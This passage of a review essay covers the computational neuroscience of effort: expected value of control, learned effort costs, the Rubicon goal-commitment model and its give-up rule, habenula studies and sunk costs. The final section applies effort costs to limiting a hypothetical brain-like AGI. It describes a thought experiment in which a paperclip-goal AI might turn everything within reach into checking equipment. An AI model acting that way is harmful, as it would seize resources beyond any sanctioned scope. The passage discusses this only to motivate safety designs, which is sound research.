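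When the leg heals, the cost falls back to 1, but the rat has stopped climbing, so its estimate stays at 2.28. One exploratory climb would lower the estimate to about 1.8, which is low enough for the rat to choose the barrier again. An agent that learns this way soon discovers when a task is harder than it thought, but it can keep overestimating a task's difficulty for as long as it avoids the task.

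People seem to learn about effort in a similar way. In *Subcortical brain circuits reflect changing motivational demands at different time scales*, Bi, Weber and colleagues (2026) had people choose between options that differed in points and required effort, without telling them how much effort to expect. A model that learned from prediction errors captured how their estimates changed from trial to trial. When the average effort in the environment was high, people also became more sensitive to effort and switched options more often. Activity in the posterior hypothalamus followed this average, while activity in part of the amygdala followed the effort needed to persist.

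Someone may start taking the stairs more often because they discovered that the climb is easier than they thought, because they became fitter, which lowers the primary cost, or because they came to mind the same exertion less. Only the last is a change in k, the weight on effort in the simple formula. Most experiments on training measure choices, which any of the three can change.

### The expected value of control

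Theories of mental effort usually start from cognitive control, the processes that keep a person on a goal despite distractions and habits. In the Stroop task, a standard test of these processes, people see a color word, such as GREEN printed in red, and have to name the ink color. Reading the word is automatic, so naming the ink color requires cognitive control.

In *The expected value of control*, Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) propose that the brain chooses both what to control and how intensely by maximizing a single quantity:

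EVC = Σ [probability of outcome × value of outcome] − cost of control

EVC stands for the expected value of control. The sum covers every possible outcome, and the probabilities depend on the control signal and the current situation. The cost rises with the intensity of control. An outcome's value includes its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best control available afterward, so a person can have good reason to work hard now for a later reward.

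Suppose a correct answer in the Stroop task is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth nothing. Half of the words match their ink, so someone who uses no control and simply reads them is right half the time. The other numbers are invented for illustration:

| Intensity of control | Chance of being correct | Cost | EVC | EVC if the reward doubles | EVC if the cost halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 5.0 | 10 | 5.0 |
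| 1 | 75% | 1 | 6.5 | 14 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 90% | 3 | 6.0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 95% | 6 | 3.5 | 13 | 6.5 |

The best intensity is 1, even though trying harder would produce more correct answers. Either doubling the reward or halving the cost raises the best intensity to 2. As in the barrier maze, an observer who sees someone try harder can't tell whether the reward or the cost has changed.

Practice also changes the chance of success. If a person eventually named 95% of the inks correctly with no control, the best intensity of control would be 0, even though the effort cost of control would not have changed. Shenhav and colleagues report that activity in the dorsal ACC falls as people practice a mental task, but this may mean only that the task needs less control.

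They assign the choice of control signal to the dorsal ACC and its execution mainly to the lateral prefrontal cortex. Some of their best evidence comes from patients who were about to have part of the cingulate removed. Neurons there responded to conflict in a task like the Stroop. Before surgery, the patients answered a conflicting trial faster if the previous trial had also been conflicting, as if they had already turned up their control. After surgery, this adjustment disappeared. These results support a role for the ACC in setting control, but they don't show that the region calculates the whole formula.

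### A model that learns when effort pays

The EVC formula describes a good choice but leaves open how an animal learns to make it. Verguts, Vassena and Silvetti (2015), in *Adaptive effort investment in cognitive and physical tasks*, offer an answer that covers both mental and physical work. They first calculate how much effort an ideal agent would invest:

value = r × effort / (difficulty + effort) − c × effort

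Here r is the reward for success and c is the cost of each unit of effort. The fraction is the chance of success, which rises with effort and falls with difficulty. Setting the slope to zero gives:

best effort = √(difficulty × r / c) − difficulty

Let r be 2 and c be 0.2. The best effort is 1.6 at a difficulty of 0.4, because very easy tasks need little effort. It rises to 2.5 at a difficulty of 2.5, then falls to zero at a difficulty of 10, where even the first bit of effort isn't worth making. Doubling c lowers the best effort at a difficulty of 2.5 to about 1.0, and makes the agent refuse any task with a difficulty of 5 or more.

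A real animal doesn't know these numbers, so Verguts and colleagues built a network that learns by trial and error. A loop between the ACC and the ventral striatum decides whether to "boost" the brain pathways that perform the task. A boost strengthens the signal relative to the noise, which makes the correct action more likely, but it has a cost. After each attempt, the network updates the value, Q, of the option it chose:

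new Q = Q + α × (reward − effort cost − Q)

In simulations of tasks like the Stroop, the network learned to boost more in blocks where most trials were difficult. When α was high enough, it also adjusted from one trial to the next, as people do.

The cost of a boost, c, stays fixed. Experience changes only Q, which combines reward and cost in a single number. A reward of 3 with a cost of 1 and a reward of 5 with a cost of 3 both produce a Q of 2, so the network can't distinguish them. If c fell, the network would have to learn the new Q through further attempts. The Rubicon model, which the next section explains, also learns about costs from experience.

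#### What the simulated loss of dopamine does

Verguts and colleagues trained the network on a version of the barrier maze, then imitated dopamine loss by making boosts unavailable. The intact network usually chose the larger reward with or without a barrier. The impaired network usually chose it when there was no barrier but avoided it when there was one, as rats with dopamine loss do.

This is a different explanation from a higher k or a lower weight on reward. In the model, an animal facing the barrier is only slightly more inclined to climb than to stay put. By the model's settings, a boost multiplies the signal by ten, which raises the chance of climbing from about 46% to 88%. Suppose the larger reward is worth 2, the smaller one 1 and a boost costs 0.2:

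- barrier arm with a boost: 0.88 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.56
- barrier arm without a boost: 0.46 × 2 = 0.92
- easy arm: almost exactly 1, because going there hardly needs a boost

The intact animal should climb the barrier, and the impaired one should take the easy arm. The impaired animal values the food just as much and dislikes work no more than before, but it no longer expects to reach the food reliably. The numbers also fit the standard control tests. If the easy arm is empty, the impaired animal should still climb, because 0.92 is better than nothing. If both arms have a barrier, it should still choose the larger reward.

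If a lower chance of success explains the choices of rats with depleted dopamine, those that head for the barrier should often stall in front of it, as Holec and colleagues' rats with ACC lesions did. Experimenters could check this on video. If the rats nearly always complete the climb once they start, a lower chance of success is a poor explanation.

### Why thinking feels costly, and whether practice could help

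Both models take the cost of effort as given. In *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) compare theories of where the cost comes from. These theories have different implications for training, although the review is mostly about explaining the cost.

People behave as if thinking hard has a cost. In the N-back task, they watch a series of letters and judge whether each one matches the letter N steps earlier. As N rises, people report more effort, and they will give up money or accept physical pain to avoid the hardest levels. Difficult tasks often take longer and produce more errors, but neither fully explains why people avoid them. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* describes experiments in which people preferred the less demanding option even when both options took the same time and were equally likely to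 produce errors.

#### Shared mental resources

In one theory, effort has a cost because the brain uses the same representations for many tasks. Sharing them helps it learn new tasks and generalize, but two tasks that share representations interfere with each other if a person does them together. Control therefore has to give one of them priority, and the cost is the opportunity cost of not doing the other, as in Kurzban and colleagues' theory.

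This theory predicts that keeping the same thing in mind for a long time is costly. In one experiment, people preferred a memory task that required frequent updating to one that required holding the same contents in mind. Daydreaming is presumably worth the same whether N is 2 or 3, so the theory can explain the greater cost of harder N-back levels only if they leave less room for daydreaming. Otto and colleagues consider this kind of account too loosely specified.

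If the bottleneck theory is right, practice should lower the cost of a task by reducing its overlap with other tasks in the brain. People can do two things at once only after extreme amounts of practice, and even then mainly when the tasks use different stimuli and responses. The benefit should therefore extend little beyond the practiced task. Removing all the overlap would take away much of the brain's ability to generalize, so the cost is unlikely to disappear.

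#### Changing expectations

An information-theoretic account measures effort by how far a person has to move from their initial expectations to reach an answer. If q is the probability they gave each response beforehand and p is the probability afterward, the distance is:

information cost = Σ p × log₂(p / q)

When a person chooses among four equally likely buttons, the effort cost of becoming certain of the right one is log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2 bits. If practice teaches them to expect that button half the time, the cost falls to 1 bit. Training should therefore lower the cost when a task has regularities to learn. In an N-back task with random letters, the next answer stays unpredictable however long a person practices, so at least that part of the cost should remain.

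#### Hard-to-reach brain states

The third account comes from network control theory, which engineers use to calculate the energy needed to push a system into a given state. Some patterns of brain activity are unstable or depend on sparsely connected regions, so the brain needs more energy to reach and hold them. The frontoparietal and cingulo-opercular networks, which support cognitive control, are well placed to push the brain into such states.

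These costs depend on the brain's wiring, so a short course of training should hardly change them. Long practice might, if it altered connections or let the brain do the same task through states that are easier to reach. But the feeling of effort could change faster than the energy used. Otto and colleagues discuss the idea that effort feels worst when a person uses a lot of energy without noticing any progress. That would explain why people absorbed in a challenging activity often don't find it effortful, and it suggests that clearer feedback could make work feel easier without reducing the energy the brain uses.

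The brain may also partly regulate how much energy it uses. When researchers increased the energy supply to neurons in the memory circuits of flies and mice, the animals stored more long-term memories, so their neurons had apparently been working below capacity. This makes it less likely that animals limit mental work only because the brain has no more energy, although it isn't direct evidence about how effort feels.

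These theories are difficult to test against one another because they often make the same predictions. Otto and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on the 1-back and the 2-back and calculated a rough measure of cost for each theory. All three measures were higher for the 2-back. A more informative experiment could have one group practice a predictable sequence and another practice a random one for the same amount of time. If practice lowered the cost much more for the predictable sequence, that would support the information account.

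### Teaching people to value effort

People sometimes seek out hard work, as when they do crosswords or choose a steep hiking route. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, review evidence that effort can add value as well as subtract it. According to psychologist Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness, effort itself becomes mildly rewarding if reward often follows it, just as money becomes rewarding through its association with what it buys. In early experiments described in *The pleasure of effort*, rats and children worked harder and persisted longer after being rewarded for a hard task than after being rewarded for an easy one.

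We can add this to the simple formula as a learned value of effort, v:

value = reward − (k − v) × effort

Training could reduce k or increase v, and choices alone reveal only the difference between them. *Training Willpower* proposes that both happen, as brain activity becomes more efficient and effort becomes associated with reward. Its review of 63 meta-analyses found that training improves performance on tasks requiring self-control and related abilities, with effects ranging from small to large. But it also distinguishes the capacity to exert control from the motivation to do so, since someone can get better at a demanding task and still not want to do it.

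#### Paying for effort instead of results

Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, tested motivation more directly. In the lab, 121 people did the N-back for about 15 minutes and earned 1 to 60 cents after each block. One group earned more for harder blocks and for stronger heart responses, which the researchers used to measure effort. The other group's rewards were random. Accuracy hardly affected payment in either group.

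Everyone then chose math problems from five levels of difficulty, knowing they would receive no money or feedback. The group that had earned money for effort chose an average level of 3.10, compared with 2.87 for the others (p = 0.029). The difference was not quite significant when the analysis didn't adjust for how good people thought they were at math (p = 0.055).

Five online experiments with a total of 1,457 people tied rewards to difficulty alone. Only two of them, including the largest, with 500 people, found a significant difference. The combined effect was 0.22 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.33. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the effort-rewarded group would pick harder problems than one from the other group about 56% of the time. The combined result is fairly convincing evidence of a small effect. Most of the samples were too small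 to detect such an effect reliably, so the mixed individual results are roughly what one would expect.

It is less clear what people learned. The effort-rewarded group did as well as the comparison group on problems of a given difficulty, so they weren't choosing hard problems and then not trying. But Clay and colleagues can't rule out that people had come to associate demanding tasks with money. The comparison group may also have learned from its random rewards that harder work pays no better, in which case part of the gap came from a drop in that group's willingness to work.

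The effect lasted through about 50 math problems, and it grew slightly among online participants. Because the math came straight after the training, we can't tell from these experiments whether the effect would last until the next day. Clay and colleagues suspect that years of rewarded effort could have stronger effects, which is plausible but much harder to test.

They also suggest why most people still avoid effort. People fail at hard tasks more often than at easy ones, and schools and employers usually reward success. People may therefore learn that effort is a sign of likely failure. If so, part of the cost of effort is learned. Clay and colleagues argue that EVC theory should include an intrinsic value of effort, which can differ from person to person.

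#### Later attempts and weak transfer

*Monitoring-Based Rewards Enhance Both Learning Performance and Metacognitive Monitoring Accuracy* describes a newer design that compares people rewarded for the difficulty of the tasks they choose with people rewarded for performance. This comparison is useful because both groups can earn money through their own actions, unlike the comparison group in Clay and colleagues' study.

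*Breaking Procrastination Down* reports an experiment in which feedback during small subtasks made effort feel more rewarding. The participants didn't report working harder, though, and the researchers doubt that a single session taught participants anything new. They think the feedback reminded people of earlier times when their effort had been rewarded. This could also explain some of the effect in other short experiments.

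Training that doesn't target the value of effort has had mixed results. In *The Effects of Online Working Memory Training on Enhancing Hedonic Processing*, people practiced memory tasks and then did the EEfRT, the button-pressing task. Only one of the four groups, people with social anhedonia, who get little pleasure from company, chose the hard option more often afterward.

Physical training can lower the primary cost as well, but it didn't appear to make effort more enjoyable in *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value* (2026). Stähler, Bieleke and colleagues assigned 62 young adults to a control group or to eight weeks of intense jumping, in three 15-minute sessions or so a week. Before and after, everyone rode an exercise bike and rated how much they enjoyed exerting themselves, from −5 to +5. When they chose their own intensity, the jumpers' average rating went from 2.11 to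 2.21 and the control group's from 1.21 to 1.13. The jumpers didn't choose to pedal harder after the training either. For both measures, the evidence favored no effect of training by roughly eight to one.

In an earlier experiment, Bernacer and colleagues gave inactive people a three-month program of gentle exercise, after which effort had less influence on their choices and produced less activity in the ACC. Stähler and colleagues list several differences that could explain why their own results conflict with this. The earlier study tested people on exercise similar to their training, while the jumpers had to transfer any benefit to cycling. The jumpers' training was also much more intense and didn't improve their general fitness, so they may have felt little reward. With only 62 people, the jumping study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Clay and colleagues found.

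Stähler and colleagues describe the evidence on transfer as mixed, even between similar tasks. The jumpers also didn't come to enjoy effort less, despite eight weeks of hard work that achieved little. Bi and colleagues' participants became more sensitive to effort when their environment demanded more of it, but they were responding to current conditions, and the experiment doesn't show that the change would have lasted after those conditions ended.

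## How do brain-based models decide when to commit and when to give up?

The simple formula treats a rat choosing an arm of the maze the same as a rat halfway up the barrier. In the Rubicon model, they are in different states. The first rat is comparing possible goals, while the second has committed to one and gives extra weight to finishing it. The model also has a give-up rule for abandoning a goal after committing to it. Randall O'Reilly and colleagues built Rubicon around PVLV, their model of phasic dopamine.

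The name "Rubicon" refers to the river that Julius Caesar crossed with his army, committing himself to civil war. According to the project's own overview, Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Rubicon*, the psychologists Heckhausen and Gollwitzer proposed the theory in 1987, and O'Reilly's group later developed it independently.

### Cautious selection and firm commitment

During goal selection, the agent looks for the goal with the best ratio of benefits to costs. It has reason to be cautious, because committing may make it miss better opportunities, and failure brings disappointment. The overview uses this caution to explain procrastination, in which people dread cleaning or doing their taxes and then find the job easier than they expected. Procrastination is weak evidence for two separate states, since people would also put off chores if they gave too little weight to later benefits.

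Once the agent has committed to a goal, it gives most weight to finishing, both because an agent that keeps switching goals rarely completes any and because a full attempt teaches it more. If someone bakes a cake carelessly and it turns out badly, they can't tell whether the recipe or the baking was at fault.

These commitments usually last seconds to minutes. A student's engaged goal might be to write the next paragraph, with the doctorate in the background as a reason for choosing it. Short goals limit the harm from a bad commitment, because the agent soon gets to choose again. In 2014, O'Reilly and colleagues proposed that the brain is strongly motivated to have at least one goal engaged at any time, so the agent shouldn't stay idle for long.

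### From a cue to an outcome

Suppose a thirsty rat is exploring a maze and sees a light at the entrance to an arm where it once found water. Its amygdala links the light with water, and several frontal areas assess whether the trip is worthwhile. In the model's technical documentation, *Rubicon Goal-Driven Motivated Behavior Model*, each area is a layer of simulated neurons that learns by predicting something:

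| Frontal area | What it represents | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | The specific outcome, such as food or water | The outcome itself |
| Infralimbic cortex | How good or bad the outcome is, without the details | Activity in the orbitofrontal layer |
| ACC | The cost of the actions required | Built-in energy and time signals |
| Prelimbic cortex | Overall utility, combining benefits and costs | Activity in the infralimbic and ACC layers |
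| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | The plan of action | The sequence of actions |

These areas influence one another, so a high predicted cost can change the plan, and a new plan can change the predicted cost. Eventually they settle on a single proposal that combines an outcome, a plan and the plan's predicted cost.

The ventral striatum accepts or rejects the proposal. Its Go cells have D1 receptors and its No cells have D2 receptors, like the two groups of cells in OpAL\*. If Go activity outweighs No activity, the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, locks the proposal into the frontal areas, and the rat is then committed to it.

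While the rat walks down the arm, the frontal areas keep the goal active and favor actions that fit the plan. They also keep the original estimates of cost and benefit, so the rat can compare them with its progress. When it reaches the water, a dopamine signal shows how the outcome compared with the expectation, the estimates adjust, and the goal switches off.

Failure is harder to recognize. If water usually arrives after five seconds and this time it doesn't, the rat senses nothing new at the fifth second. The absence of water matters only because the rat is still expecting it. PVLV already included a dopamine dip for missing rewards, produced by the lateral habenula, a small structure next to the thalamus. In Rubicon, a missing reward counts as a failed goal, and the habenula determines when to stop waiting. It then switches off the goal and triggers the dip, which should reflect the effort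 spent as well as the missing water.

### How the ACC layer learns costs

The ACC layer receives primary cost signals for energy and time. During the trip, it predicts these signals from moment to moment and corrects its predictions as the signals arrive. At the entrance to the arm, before the rat commits, it also has to predict the total cost, which it can learn only when the trip is over.

If an arm is ten steps long and each step has an effort cost of 0.3, the total is 3. The rat can learn the effort cost of one step almost at once, but it has to finish the trip to learn the total. If it turns back after four steps, it has accumulated only 1.2. Abandoned trips could therefore make an arm seem to take less effort than it does, although the dopamine dip for giving up should also make the rat less likely to choose that arm again.

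Rats with ACC lesions climb less, which a loss of cost estimates alone wouldn't explain. The ACC layer also helps maintain the whole goal, so damage might weaken the rat's commitment as well as its sense of cost.

### The give-up rule

The documentation gives the probability of abandoning an engaged goal as:

P(give up) = 1 / (1 + Wcontinue / Wgiveup)

Wcontinue and Wgiveup are the total weights in favor of continuing and of giving up. Utility, timing and progress each contribute to both totals. When the totals are equal, continuing and giving up are equally likely.

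The utility term compares the cost accumulated so far with the expected benefit:

- Wgiveup = U × cost
- Wcontinue = U × benefit

U sets how much utility counts relative to timing and progress. If utility is the only term, U cancels out and the rule becomes:

P(give up) = cost / (cost + benefit)

Suppose the expected benefit is 6, the accumulated cost rises by 1 at each step, and the agent applies the rule once per step. The last two columns show what happens if every step costs twice as much:

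| Step | Accumulated cost | Chance of giving up at this step | Chance of still pursuing the goal | Chance of giving up, cost doubled | Chance of still pursuing, cost doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14% | 86% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 64% | 40% | 45% |
| 3 | 3 | 33% | 43% | 50% | 22.5% |

Doubling the cost roughly halves the chance that the agent is still pursuing the goal after three steps. If the benefit doubles too, the chance returns to 43%, because only the ratio of cost to benefit matters. The agent's learned estimate of the benefit can be wrong. An agent that mistakenly expects a benefit of 12 instead of 6, at the original cost, has a 63% chance of continuing past the third step.

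The rule therefore sets no absolute limit on effort. The chance of still pursuing the goal after ten steps is about 0.2% with an expected benefit of 6, but 91% with an expected benefit of 600. The documentation does describe a maximum effort in one case, when the agent investigates an unfamiliar cue and finds nothing.

#### Timing and progress

The timing term covers the chance that a late reward isn't coming at all. As the expected moment approaches and passes, a signal in the ventral striatum adds up. Let S be that sum, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let V be how much the sum has been changing recently, on the same scale:

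- Wgiveup = T × S × (1 − V)
- Wcontinue = T × (1 − S) × V

T sets how much timing counts. The two weights are equal when S equals V, so timing favors giving up once S exceeds V. That normally happens when the sum is high and has stopped changing, which suggests the window for the reward has closed.

The progress term depends on how fast the estimated distance to the goal is shrinking. The rule multiplies that rate by a weight, M, then adds the result to Wcontinue and subtracts it from Wgiveup. Moving away from the goal makes the rate negative, so the term lowers Wcontinue and raises Wgiveup.

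The three terms can have opposing effects on the chance of giving up. If a rat has an expected benefit of 6, an accumulated cost of 3 and a U of 1, utility alone gives it a 33% chance of giving up. If the water is also late, with S at 0.9, V at 0.1 and T at 5, timing adds 4.05 to Wgiveup and 0.05 to Wcontinue, which raises the chance to 54%. If the rat is still getting closer at a rate of 1, and M is 2, Wgiveup falls to 5.05, Wcontinue rises to 8.05 and the chance drops to 39%. With a much larger M, Wgiveup would fall below zero and the formula would no longer produce a probability, so a working version needs a floor.

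#### What the rule leaves out

The cost in the utility term is the effort the rat has already used. A rat with one step to go therefore has the same utility term as a rat with ten to go, if both have used the same effort so far and expect the same reward. Comparing the benefit with the remaining cost would make more sense. The progress term only partly makes up for this, since it measures how fast the rat is approaching and not how close it is.

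Opportunity cost has only a small role. The documentation relates the utility term to the marginal value theorem, but the equations include neither the average reward rate nor the value of the next-best goal. Time counts only as part of the accumulated cost. An agent that moved to a richer environment would not give up sooner unless something also raised the cost assigned to its time.

The documentation also describes the agent as generally reluctant to give up, because quitting would mean accepting its accumulated costs as disappointment. None of the three terms includes this reluctance. In the equations, accumulated cost can only push the agent toward quitting.

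An agent could avoid the disappointment by changing its plan while keeping the goal. The designers see a danger of "mission creep", since a series of revisions could commit the agent to far more work than it originally accepted. For future versions, they suggest that a revised plan should not require much more effort than the first and that the effort already spent should still count.

### What the simulated maze can do

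*choose* (2025), one of the project's programs, puts a simulated rodent in a maze with several arms. A cue at the entrance to each arm signals what is at the end, and the arms can differ in length and in the effort they require. A reward's value depends on the rodent's current needs, so water is worth more to a thirsty rodent. At first, a built-in instinct makes the rodent turn until it sees a useful cue, walk forward and consume the reward. The simulated cortex gradually learns to take over. The project has yet to implement parts of the instinct.

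*Rubicon Choose Results* (2024) reported the first results. The maze had six arms, three of them worse than the others, and the developers ran each condition 25 times. The rodent learned to predict which arms had less reliable rewards, smaller rewards or higher effort costs, and it chose those arms less often. When the arms differed only in reward size, its preference for the better ones weakened with training. Once it predicted each reward accurately, the dopamine signals from good and bad arms became more alike.

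The effort results are less impressive. The model compresses effort costs, so only large differences changed the rodent's choices. It also evaluates each arm separately, and the developers think finer choices will require a way to compare options directly.

The simulation can predict costs, select a goal, keep it active and learn from the outcome. It can also decide to give up, in which case the simulated habenula ends the goal through a simple switch that clears the frontal layers. However, the developers list unresolved faults in the timing of this decision, and the maze results show which arms the rodent enters but not when it turns back. The documentation presents its claims about what each brain area does as hypotheses. The least clear part is how an agent learns new plans, and the treatment of subgoals that have no biological reward of their own is also unfinished.

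### The lateral habenula and disengagement

The best evidence for the habenula's role comes from *Tonic activity in lateral habenula neurons promotes disengagement from reward-seeking behavior* (Sleezer, Post and colleagues, 2021). Mice poked their noses into a port on one side of a box to get water on the other side. They got nothing on 20% of trials and a double portion on another 20%. The researchers recorded habenula activity using a protein that glows when neurons are active.

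Habenula neurons responded briefly to missing rewards, as PVLV assumes, but their activity changed most when mice stopped working toward the end of a 30-minute session. It rose and stayed high for minutes, then fell if the mouse started again. These mice had probably drunk enough, because they moved about as fast as before and tended to stop after getting water, not after missing it. Activity was also high when mice stopped working in another version of the task, which alternated five-minute periods with and without water. In both versions, activity began to rise about ten trials before the mice stopped.

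To test whether this activity makes mice stop, the researchers used light to inhibit the habenula in five mice and compared them with five controls. If the light came on while a mouse was working, the mouse completed more trials before its next two-minute break (p = 0.032). If it came on during a break, the mouse did not return to work sooner. In sessions without water, inhibition had no significant effect on either measure. Sleezer and colleagues compare the habenula to a brake, which has no effect when nothing is driving the animal forward.

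The experiment supports a role for the habenula in quitting, but it doesn't match Rubicon's version of that role very well. In the model, a goal would last for about one poke and one drink. The mice stopped working for minutes at a time, often after a successful trial, so the habenula seems to affect whether a mouse takes up another goal as well as whether it abandons the current one. And if the habenula detects when a reward isn't coming, inhibiting it should have had the largest effect when there was no water. It had no clear effect then, although with five mice in each group the experiment could have missed one.

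Dopamine neurons in the midbrain didn't show these slow changes. Their bursts and dips followed rewards, but their background activity was about the same whether or not the mice were working. The habenula's sustained signal may therefore reach the rest of the brain by another route, possibly through the median raphe in the brainstem.

Exploring other options is also an alternative to carrying on. Rozenbaum (2025), in *Animal research deep dive*, describes research at University College London that identified circuits in mice for persevering, exploring alternatives and disengaging. Under Rubicon's rule, the agent can only carry on or give up, so it has to give up before it can explore anything else.

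### Ignoring better alternatives

People also tend to stay with a goal after a better one appears. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which 30 people filled fishing nets with octopus, crab or fish. On each turn, they saw how much of each was on offer and chose one. Players earned a reward only for a full net, and a net could hold only one kind of seafood, so switching meant emptying it. The offers drifted from turn to turn, and each had a 10% chance of a sudden large change, so the best move was sometimes to empty a half-full net and switch.

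The researchers compared the players with a program that simulated possible future offers and chose whichever seafood would fill a net soonest. Players switched less readily than the program, and their reluctance grew as the net filled. As they got closer to finishing, they responded less to a fall in the current offer (which the researchers call frustration) and to a rise in an alternative (temptation), and the effect of temptation shrank more.

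A separate memory test suggests that players may persist too long because they overlook alternatives, rather than weighing and rejecting them. Players briefly saw pictures of the three kinds of seafood, then had to click where each had been. They were faster and more accurate for the kind they were collecting, even though the test had no effect on later offers. Those with a stronger bias toward their current goal on this test also tended to persist too long in the game (r = 0.50), though with only 30 people the size of that correlation is very uncertain.

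The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobe, tracked players' progress between decisions. Among 26 other people with brain damage, those with damage to this region were less overcommitted and did better at the game. Rubicon places much of its goal representation in and around the vmPFC, so it would predict weaker commitment after such damage. The region probably has other roles too. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, a 2026 review, implicates both it and the ventral striatum in choosing goals.

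### Why stubborn goals might be useful

In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025), Holton, Niv and Jill O'Reilly (not the Randall O'Reilly behind Rubicon) argue that commitment often helps outside the laboratory, even though the better performance of people with vmPFC damage can make it look like a flaw. They give three reasons.

Committing to a goal leaves less to think about. Someone who has decided to cycle to work can concentrate on the route and ignore the bus timetable. Gershman (2025) makes a similar point mathematically in *Subjective functions*. Once an agent has fixed a goal, it only has to find good actions for that goal, which is a much smaller problem. But the agent may then keep pursuing a bad goal, as Gershman also points out.

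Commitment also protects a decision from passing temptations. People often prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one when both are far away, then switch when the smaller one is within reach. Someone who stops reconsidering after making a good decision is less likely to reverse it when tempted.

The third reason is that a concrete goal can provide motivation when the real purpose is too abstract to guide each action. People may play football for exercise and company, but during the match they mainly want to score. Wanting to score can also keep them playing when the match no longer serves either purpose.

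This is a plausible account of why stubbornness might have evolved, but the fishing game mostly shows its downside. The account would have better support if people committed more strongly when distractions are likely or when reconsidering takes a lot of effort. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly list whether people adjust their commitment in this way as an open question.

They also ask how an agent in a Rubicon model can give up a goal if it stops deliberating after it commits. They suggest that it could monitor only the current goal and reconsider when that goal falls below a stored standard, such as a long-term average or an expected rate of progress. O'Reilly's give-up rule already does something like this, since its utility, timing and progress terms all concern the current goal.

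However, the rule makes an engaged agent too persistent. It has no term for alternatives, so the agent ignores better offers entirely, whereas players in the fishing game did respond to them, especially early on. Rubicon's documentation suggests that one hemisphere might keep track of an alternative while the other pursues the goal, but the current model doesn't include this.

The rule also doesn't capture how commitment grows as people near the end of a goal. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly describe a proposal by Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) that people value a goal by its momentum, which is progress so far multiplied by the rate of progress. Someone who is 80% finished has four times the momentum of someone who is 20% finished and advancing at the same rate, but Rubicon's progress term would be the same for both.

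### Sunk costs

The traditional explanation of overcommitment is the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue because they have already spent time, money or effort they can't recover. On one account, people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so they work harder to avoid making a loss final.

Sunk costs can't fully explain why people stick with a goal. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly describe an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals. Those who learned the costs only after choosing tended to stick with their choice even when the costs favored the other goal, although they hadn't yet invested anything. In the fishing game, by contrast, a fuller net meant both more progress and a larger investment, so either could explain the growing reluctance to switch.

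Experiments on waiting separate the two more clearly. In the Restaurant Row task, rats or mice visit four feeding sites, where a tone signals how long they must wait for food. They can skip the offer, or accept it and still leave before the food arrives. An animal that has waited 5 seconds of a 15-second offer has 10 seconds left, and so does one that has waited 15 seconds of a 25-second offer, but the second animal is more likely to stay. People waiting for short videos behave similarly.

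Ott, Masset and colleagues (2021), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, showed that this pattern can appear in an agent that ignores past costs. Suppose a mouse is impatient on half of its visits, when it will wait up to 20 seconds, and patient on the other half, when it will wait up to 30. It always accepts a 15-second offer but accepts a 25-second offer only when patient. With 10 seconds left, something reduces its patience by 12 seconds. On an impatient visit it will now wait only 8 more seconds, so it leaves, while on a patient visit it will still wait 18, so it stays. It therefore abandons half of the shorter waits and none of the longer ones, even though it ignores the time already spent.

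Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022) replied in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* with a version of Ott and colleagues' model in which the agent accepts every offer. The apparent sunk-cost effect was just as strong, and they concluded that it came from how the model's threshold for quitting changes over time. But accepting every offer only reduces the selection problem, because impatient agents still drop out during the wait, so the dispute isn't settled.

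Redish and colleagues also found that the effect appeared mainly when animals and people had accepted a longer wait than they usually would, a pattern that was clear in five of six datasets. Once the remaining wait was short enough to make the offer a good one, the time already spent waiting no longer mattered. They interpret this as a struggle over whether to correct a mistake, although Ott and colleagues' model produces the same pattern.

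Attention also seems to matter. In *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* (2021), people with a distracting task accepted fewer waits but were less likely to quit the ones they had accepted. Someone who isn't watching the countdown has fewer occasions to reconsider. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* (2021) applied the sunk-cost analysis to lever presses instead of seconds. Mice often returned to a lever that now required an unreasonable number of presses and kept pressing until they got the food.

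If sunk costs do influence these decisions, their effect is the opposite of what Rubicon's utility term predicts. When the same food is 10 seconds away, an animal that has waited 15 seconds has a higher accumulated cost than one that has waited 5, so the term makes it more likely to leave, but the animals that had waited longer were more likely to stay. Adding the reluctance to accept disappointment could reverse the prediction, but only if that reluctance grew faster than the pressure to quit from the accumulated cost.

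## How could a designer use effort costs to limit a brain-like AGI?

A designer could give a brain-like AGI an effort cost, so that at some point it values continuing less than stopping. AI researchers call the aim mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal until the result is good enough instead of searching for the best achievable one. The online forum LessWrong collects ideas for it under the tag *Mild Optimization*, and several of them penalize an AI for using time, energy or thought. Brain-like AGI is still hypothetical, so any step from the neuroscience to a design is an inference.

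Even a modest goal may need such a limit. *On Regularised Utility Functions* (2019), a blog post about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI whose only goal is to make one million paperclips. The AI can never be completely sure it has succeeded, so it always gains a little by counting again and might turn everything within reach into checking equipment. Changing the goal to any number from 900,000 to 1,100,000 doesn't help, because the AI can still doubt whether it is inside the range.

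An effort cost gives the AI a reason to stop recounting to check that it has succeeded. Suppose the goal is worth 100, the AI is 99% sure it has succeeded, and each recount halves the remaining doubt. The first recount is worth 0.5, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and the fourth about 0.06. With an effort cost of 0.1 per recount, the AI should stop after three, whereas with no effort cost it should never stop.

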